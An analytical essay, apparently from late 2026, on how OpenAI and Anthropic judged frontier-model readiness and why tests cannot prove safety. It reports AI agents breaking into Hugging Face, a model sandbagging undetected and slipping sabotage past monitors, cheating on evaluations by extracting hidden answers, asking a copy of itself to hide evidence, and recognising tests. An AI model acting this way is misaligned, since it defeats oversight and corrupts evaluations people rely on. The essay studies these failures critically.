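In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) compromised the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then began its first training pause of the summer, stopping some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It used the time to isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and raise its alignment standards. Astra had played no part in the attack, and OpenAI did not attribute this pause to a capability threshold. Afterwards it resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

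In early August, a few days of internal evaluations showed a significant advance in Astra's coding and cybersecurity capabilities. On the night of 6 August, after also considering expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model is Critical, and OpenAI began to strengthen them before it had confirmed Astra's level. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring Astra's chain of thought whenever the model worked as an agent, even in training, and the monitors could trigger a security response to interrupt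 it.

OpenAI was cautious to act on a suspicion, because if it had waited for proof, it would have kept developing a possibly dangerous model under the old controls. But it stopped only the work that didn't meet the new controls, and Senator Bernie Sanders thought this broke a promise. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, reproduces the letter Sanders sent to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In it, he reminded OpenAI that in 2025 it had said it would "halt further development" of a Critical model until strong safeguards were in place, and he demanded that all three companies pause.

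OpenAI both wrote the new requirements and decided when it had met them. It could say that it had kept its word, because the work that continued met those requirements. If a company promises to stop until its safeguards are adequate and also defines "adequate", it may never have to stop for long.

On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run that it had held back for longer than the others. Under its stated rule, the run's environment first had to meet new safety and security requirements. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. The larger held-back runs were for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI was training a successor four days before it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level.

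By the time of that announcement, on 1 September, OpenAI had much better evidence than a benchmark score. Some answers to the public exploit-writing test might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, it built an attack that, once someone opened a single file, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it found several flaws and combined them to give an ordinary user account full control.

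In the same post, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". The safeguards had to address both criminal use of the model and unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Further filters and account checks would have to catch the rest. To test for unauthorised behaviour, OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack and gave the models a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to break in during 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did.

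These results suggest that Astra was safer than Sol when someone tried to misuse it and when it had a chance to cheat. They do not show that it was safe enough, because Astra could also do more damage than Sol if a safeguard failed. The rule OpenAI applied sets no numerical threshold, so the decision depended on how the company's leaders interpreted "sufficiently".

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to more people doing defensive work. It warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI's willingness to inconvenience paying customers suggests that it had some interest in caution.

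On release day, OpenAI also disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI weighed this against its finding that Astra behaved better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model is better at avoiding them. OpenAI gave no rule for weighing Astra's better behaviour against the difficulty of monitoring it, so this too was a matter of judgement.

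OpenAI's three posts about Astra make it hard to tell who made the judgement. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, management decides and the board committee oversees the process. The posts mention neither the group nor the committee and always give the decision-maker as "we", so a reader cannot tell whether the advisers recommended the release, asked for more time or disagreed among themselves.

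OpenAI reached the opposite decision on the next model. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had praised the first Astra for this quality four weeks earlier. The decision fits the requirement that a Critical model meet a "very high standard for alignment", although OpenAI had not said what score would satisfy it. The decision is also the best evidence that the internal procedure can stop a release. It delayed the product line only briefly, since GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by late November, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

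### Anthropic drops a pledge and then delays a model

Anthropic's original policy had a clearer stopping rule than OpenAI's. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to pause unilaterally. According to GovAI, Anthropic's main justification is a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what every frontier developer does, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down.

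In the earlier example of five developers, if one stops, the industry's yearly risk falls by only about one percentage point, and that gain would disappear if the other four responded by taking slightly larger risks. But the benefit could be much greater if one company's restraint makes it easier for the others to slow down. The case for dropping the pledge therefore depends on a prediction about how rivals would behave.

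In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of its safety plans and a Risk Report every three to six months. It has also listed what it will do alone and, separately, what it thinks every developer should have to do. thezvi calls the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and says that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. The second list describes what would keep the whole industry safe, so whenever Anthropic does less than what is on it, it falls short of its own standard for adequate safety.

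Anthropic still slowed down more than once in 2026 without the pledge. According to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), the company paused training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July, and was the second of the leading labs to disclose a pause that summer. It wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and the product teams stopped developing new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before its assignment ended.

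On 30 November Amodei announced a slowdown that no incident had prompted. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation and describes steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily towards them. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by then, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company also held back the general release of some newer models until the filters that detect misuse improve.

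The third measure concerns recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, though alignment, safety and security research are exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, and it is less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait he wants Congress to require. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the engineer's blog Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research, and that Amodei did not say whether anyone would check compliance with the wait or publish a record of it. The exemption could matter a good deal, because a better tool for finding errors in a model's training might make the next model more capable as well as safer.

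In June, Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, as The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported. The November delay does not quite contradict this, since Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and he was giving up weeks, not an indefinite period. But he also called six weeks substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so he evidently thought Anthropic could accept losing some ground.

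A delay in pretraining also doesn't stop other kinds of progress, because a company can keep applying the later stages of training to its existing base model. Anthropic has no rule for when this pause should end, because the February policy removed the rule that would have required one. The executives who chose the delay will decide in January whether it has lasted long enough.

### Doubts among the staff

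Some of the people who work most closely with the models think their employers are moving too fast. In July 2026 employees of the leading labs signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that warned of a "real risk" that capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wanted the industry and governments to develop ways to slow progress later, but did not ask for an immediate pause.

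thezvi collected the reasons that several people gave for signing. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures by September, said that most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Drake Thomas of Anthropic was much gloomier. He put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at around 40 per cent, though he described the figure as very approximate. He wanted time for independent auditing, better methods of looking inside models and investigations of individual cases of misbehaviour. Ball and Thomas could sign the same letter because it asked only for the ability to slow down, and left open how much slowing would be enough.

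The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving went further than the letter. He argued that it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier lab, and rejected the idea that the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing whatever the others do. He thought the danger had become great enough that a lab should stop for its own sake, and that stopping would make it easier for the rest to follow. His argument directly opposes the one Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge. Irving conceded that his argument holds only if the situation is dangerous enough, and the labs' staff disagree about whether it is.

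By September, people with a good deal of authority shared these doubts. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger thought the company was trying its best but said that it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that in the same week OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Brundage had made a similar judgement in 2024 as a departing adviser, whereas Hubinger and Pachocki were responsible for the work they were judging.

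On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. According to Daily Sabah's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some thought the problems could be fixed.

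The sources worried that more capable models were getting better at earning rewards by cheating in reinforcement learning, and would get around their own restrictions if that raised their score. They also worried that the most advanced models appeared to hide their reasoning, or to write a false account of it to satisfy the monitors. Parekh reports that in some internal tests the models had become difficult, or even impossible, to contain fully. Employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

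An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us", according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic also pointed to the delay in pretraining. As reported, neither company denied that the doubts were widespread.

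The report does not show how widespread the dissent was. The two dozen people who knew about the debate were not necessarily all dissenters, and "many" could mean a small minority at companies that employ thousands. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check how much they had seen. Still, their account of the monitoring problem fits what OpenAI had published about Astra in September. Anthropic's reply also made a fair point against some of its own employees, because a company that stops releasing its models but keeps using them for research still risks losing control of them, and outsiders learn less about it.

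### Whether a company can judge itself fairly

The usual objection to all these procedures is that developers profit from judging themselves ready. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The company listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Before the listing, Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* pointed out that each new capability could help OpenAI and Anthropic justify a share offering or the next round of investment. thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, which it can hardly pay for without more capable models to sell.

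His reading of the prospectus suggests an even more direct conflict. He describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Recursive self-improvement is also one of the things Amodei wants the law to slow down. When Anthropic decides whether a new model may help with research on its successor, it is judging an activity it has told investors it needs.

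Anthropic's founders control most ordinary votes, so public investors cannot force a release that the founders think unsafe. The company also warns investors in its prospectus that it may give up opportunities for the sake of its mission. But the share structure protects Anthropic from only one source of pressure, and it works only if the founders want to be careful. As the Los Angeles Times observes, investors have to take it on faith that the founders will always do the right thing, and so does everyone else.

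Critics also accuse the companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound impressive. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was too powerful for general release. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?* pointed out that the company had built the model and run the tests, and that it stood to gain if people believed the results. The article still took the warning seriously, partly because Apple, Google and other companies joined Anthropic's project to find and fix the flaws that Mythos had exposed. Google competes with Anthropic, so it had little reason to help with its marketing.

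The November delay drew the same accusation. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date for pretraining or will see the run begin. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its October prospectus, then presented it as leadership on safety after the listing. Its products still came out on time, and new versions of its two strongest models went on sale ten days before its shares did. But a false statement in the prospectus would expose the company to legal action, so it is reasonable to believe that the delay was real.

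The share price does not establish what the delay cost. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors were untroubled. But the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, so index funds had to buy it regardless of what Amodei wrote.

Defenders of the companies can reply that developers know their models best and have made real sacrifices. The Astra case supports the first point, since OpenAI's staff noticed the model's new abilities within days, before outsiders had used it. On the second, Amodei says Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months by holding Mythos back from February to June. When Calvin attacked Anthropic's record, Amodei also cited its strict filters on biological information, its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies and its support for California's AI safety law. Calvin's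 criticisms include huge purchases of computing power, the abandoned pledge and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. thezvi accepts that Amodei's choices involved sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to make them.

Lists like these cannot settle the argument, because each side can find a selfish or a principled motive for almost anything on them. It is more useful to separate a developer's judgement that its model is dangerous from its judgement that its safeguards are good enough. Outsiders can often find support for the first. OpenAI, for example, was reporting the new software flaws that Astra found to the people who maintain the software, who could check whether they were real. Outsiders have much less evidence about the second, on which the company's revenue depends, because the company runs the tests, sets the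 standard and makes the decision.

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants the law to require independent testing. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely or how he would find out if he were wrong.

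## Why tests cannot settle whether a developer is ready

A company that doubted its own safety judgement would probably start by running more tests. Tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability. When GPT-6 Astra took control of a computer through a hardened browser, OpenAI's experts had proof that it could. If it had failed, they would have learned only that it had not managed the attack with the tools, instructions and time it was given. The model might have lacked the ability, the testers might have failed to bring it out, or the model might have held back.

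It is just as hard to prove that safeguards work. A filter that has blocked a thousand requests may still let a later one through, and a single such request is enough to show that the filter can fail. Tests can therefore show that a developer is unready far more easily than they can show that it is ready.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a model misbehaves in a fraction p of cases. Testers run n trials, each independent of the others and typical of real use, and see no misbehaviour. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set that chance to 5 per cent and solve for p:

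(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. After 3,000 clean trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, the testers would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. The results are consistent with a true rate of zero or one just under 0.1 per cent.

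A failure rate of one in a thousand would be tolerable in a chatbot if each failure were just a rude answer, but an agent that carries out a million tasks a day would fail 1,000 times daily at that rate. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial failed.

Testers would also struggle to make the trials independent. If they write 100 scenarios and run each one 30 times, they have 3,000 trials, but a model that behaves well in a scenario once will probably do so again. In the worst case, only 100 trials count and the bound on the failure rate is 3 per cent. Typical use is also the wrong sample for some dangers, because people who attack a model keep trying requests until they find one that works.

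Now suppose the model recognises a random fifth of the tests and behaves well in them for that reason. Those 600 trials don't show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. The other 2,400 still count, so the bound rises only to 0.125 per cent.

Testers learn much less if the model recognises the dangerous cases in particular. Perhaps only 30 of the 3,000 trials give it a real opportunity to do serious harm, and those 30 look staged. Even if the model recognised none of them, 30 trials could only show that the rate of serious harm is below about 10 per cent. If it recognises all 30, the tests set no limit on that rate, and running another 3,000 trials without such an opportunity would not help.

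### Models that recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from each, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from early 2025, so its score is more likely to understate than overstate what current models can do.

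In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, reported that models were less likely to misbehave covertly when they believed they were being tested.

Nobody can simply correct for this effect, as METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that the model reasoned a good deal about its test environment. It also cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly overt ways, and in incidents that OpenAI shared, it had tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR was partly reassured, because a company that catches and reports clumsy misbehaviour would probably notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. But METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer of these tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection.

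Ten weeks later OpenAI released Astra, whose results fit that description. Unlike Sol, it never tried to break into other systems when OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may well be right that Astra is better behaved, but a model that had become better at recognizing such tests would also have made no attempts, and repeating the same test would not show which explanation is correct.

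Reading the model's chain of thought might, if the model wrote down what it was doing. OpenAI's finding that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's weakens this check, and it also makes the monitors' counts harder to interpret:

rate of flags = rate of misbehaviour × share of misbehaviour that the monitor catches

In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol. If the monitor caught the same share of misbehaviour in both models, Astra misbehaved about half as often. But if it caught 80 per cent of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40 per cent of Astra's (figures chosen for illustration), the two models misbehaved about equally often. Researchers can estimate these shares by staging misbehaviour and counting how much the monitor catches, but the estimates may not hold for kinds of misbehaviour they did not think to stage.

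METR praised OpenAI for training Sol without penalising what the model wrote in its chain of thought. A model penalised for writing "I will cheat" may learn to cheat without writing it. METR also thought that no conventional test before release could establish whether a model had merely become better at evading its monitors, because establishing that would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

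### Scores that depend on the set-up

Even when a model is trying its best, the testers' choices can change its score enormously. METR's time horizon comes from a curve fitted to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. A simple form of the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. To estimate h well, METR needs many tasks shorter than h and many longer, including long ones that the model fails.

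Sol's cheating made this impossible. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to uncover the hidden tests used to grade its work. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. It got three very different results depending on how it counted the attempts in which Sol cheated.

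| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The longest of these times, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR regarded none of the three estimates as robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but none of Astra.

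Honest models are also hard to measure, because METR has few long tasks. Only five of the 228 in its suite take 16 hours or more, The Decoder reports. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper limit. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. The estimate was twice that of the previous leader, but Lee says the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

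Some critics think the measure would mislead even with more long tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic because software scores them, no other agents are involved and mistakes rarely have consequences. He also thinks METR timed too few people, from too narrow a group, to know how long the tasks take. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that the graph covers only software work and that a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable. If β is 1, for example, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours at 50 per cent success would have a horizon of 2.8 hours at 80 per cent and about 36 minutes at 95 per cent.

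Marcus's point matters a great deal to an employer but less to someone worried about attacks. An attacker who succeeds half the time has a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, so a 50 per cent threshold may be too strict for judging danger.

A model's test score also depends on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzle benchmark, consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out. On the day Astra launched, the foundation scored it at 62.7 per cent with its standard software and at 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working context. The first result is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they all get the same software, but the second is a better guide to what a determined user could get out of Astra. A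 developer that tests for a dangerous ability with only one set-up may underestimate the model by a similar margin, and outsiders may find the better set-up after release.

### Experiments that finish too late

A trial with human volunteers can show whether a model helps a novice do laboratory work, which benchmarks cannot. The research group Active Site ran one in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. Their tasks together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

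Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely.

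If a developer truthfully reported that the trial found no significant effect, a critic could still correctly reply that it had not ruled out a large one. A bigger trial would give a more precise estimate, but researchers would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase in the completion rate from 5 to 10 per cent.

The trial tested models from mid-2025, which developers had replaced before the results came out. By December 2026 the evidence was almost a year and a half old. A trial of today's models would probably also be out of date by the time it was published, unless progress slowed. Such a trial is still useful because it tests the assumption that a model that answers biology questions well also makes people better at laboratory work, but it cannot show that a model built after the trial began is safe.

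### How much AI speeds up AI research

The same delay affects attempts to measure whether AI is speeding up its own development, where it could do more harm. Anthropic has reported that Claude does a large share of the company's research and development. Staff who use the strongest internal model estimate that they are, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These figures come from informal polls and interviews.

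If a twelvefold gain in productivity produced twelve times the progress, Anthropic would now be doing twelve years' work in one, but METR estimates that it is doing about two. People may overrate how much AI helps them, and a much faster programmer still has to wait for experiments to run. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff opinion in May, finding that the survey in the company's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions poorly.

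Anthropic's own threshold therefore concerns progress, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace at which models improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. The doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

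Tests of individual models can't settle whether the pace has doubled. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had also saturated by August, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to separate them (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The company looked at trends instead, and said in its public report that the acceleration was less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it said the true figure could plausibly be above two.

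METR, which read the private version of Anthropic's report, calculated from one of the report's indicators that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.97. The public version's "less than 2" is also accurate, but its readers could easily have imagined a figure further below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking that they had not.

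METR also made its own estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, after its staff had worked at the company for 11 weeks between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and compared how fast the models' scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

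When METR included every developer's models, the ratio fell to 1.4. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier models scored below their true ability, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR estimated a ratio of about 2 for well-specified tasks, and said that it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

Much of the case that AI R&D is accelerating depends on models the public has never seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but that this explanation fails once internal models are included. An outsider who tracked public releases carefully could therefore have concluded in good faith that the pace had not changed.

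A faster pace matters more if AI is causing it, since better models could then speed it up again. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Taken literally, that guess means AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, out of a total rise to 1.9 times. METR also found that models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without people. It had no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year.

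An outside test of public models makes AI look much less useful to researchers. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model. People had worked on this problem for two years and spent about $2,500 on each further 1 per cent of speedup. The best two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. Both this result and Anthropic's could be right, because the project was already highly optimised and METR's models worked alone, whereas Anthropic's researchers work alongside stronger models.

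On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold for a doubled pace. According to Zinner, it based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two judgements are compatible because the published assessment concerned a single model, while the statement to investors concerned the company's whole research effort.

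It makes sense to let a company's expectation of faster progress count, because a benchmark can show that progress only after the research behind it is finished. A company that waits for proof will always act late. Anthropic warned in its October filing that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In an amendment a week later, it admitted that this had already happened.

But outsiders cannot check an expectation as they can check a measurement. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Zinner notes that the withheld material included forecasts for future models. KSL reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted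 that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show rivals how to achieve it.

### A deadline that nobody knows

Because the pace of progress is uncertain, so is the time a developer has left to prepare. Suppose a safeguard must be ready before models make as much progress as they would have made in two years at the old pace. The developer has about 18 months if progress is now 1.3 times as fast, and eight months if it is 3 times as fast. METR considers both rates credible. The calculation assumes that the pace does not change again in the meantime.

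Forecasters disagree by far more than this. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed its threshold. The report surprised some well-informed people. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI timelines, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 per cent this year. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says the report changed the minds of some experts who had thought recursive self-improvement was further off.

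Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is widening. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time in real work grew far more slowly than the well-known forecasts predicted.

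The two sides are partly describing different things. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Naam objects that real research is seldom well specified. They also rely on data from different companies. Naam says he uses little data from Anthropic because it has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. So the fastest estimate comes from one company's benchmarks and the slowest from its rivals' daily work, and nobody has published both kinds of evidence for the same developer.

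More data of the same kind might not help much, because several curves fit the past two years well but can give very different forecasts for the next two. Epoch AI, a research institute, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. Two separate straight lines fitted best, with models that reason before answering improving two to three times as fast as those that do not. But other accelerating curves also fitted well, and Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

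Forecasts of artificial general intelligence can also differ by decades depending on how it is defined. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Grace and colleagues asked some when machines would outperform people at every task, and the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. They asked others when it would be possible to automate every occupation, and the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116. The two conditions are nearly the same, yet the dates are 69 years apart. A company that wants more time can therefore cite a respectable forecast with a later date.

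### Who should bear the uncertainty

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 countries, calls this predicament the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before they have good evidence of a danger may adopt unnecessary or ineffective measures, but if they wait, the danger may arrive before society has any protection. With most technologies, waiting does little harm and brings better evidence, but each new AI model can make the previous year's evidence obsolete.

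A simple calculation explains why the burden of proof matters so much. Let B be the benefit of releasing a model, L the loss from a catastrophe and p the probability that the release causes one. On average the release is worthwhile only if:

p × L < B

If the catastrophe would be a million times as bad as the release is good, p has to be below one in a million. No realistic programme of tests can bring the bound that low, even if the tests are representative. A developer that has to prove its model safe will therefore fail, however safe the model is. If a regulator has to prove the model dangerous instead, it may be unable to do so until somebody gets hurt.

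People who would count uncertainty against release emphasise that some harms, such as a pandemic or the theft of model weights, are permanent, while a government can lift a restriction that turns out to be needless. They can add that the developer should pay for the evidence, because it profits from the release and is in the best position to reduce the uncertainty. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof for regulation tends to produce neglect, and they compare the demand for such proof with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries.

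Their opponents reply that delay can also do permanent harm. A patient may die while a useful model waits for approval, and a company that withholds a model good at finding software flaws also withholds it from the people who fix them. Demands for proof of safety can continue indefinitely, since a critic can always think of another untested case. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warn that trying to confine powerful AI to a few trusted companies concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They would rather make society resilient to whatever goes wrong.

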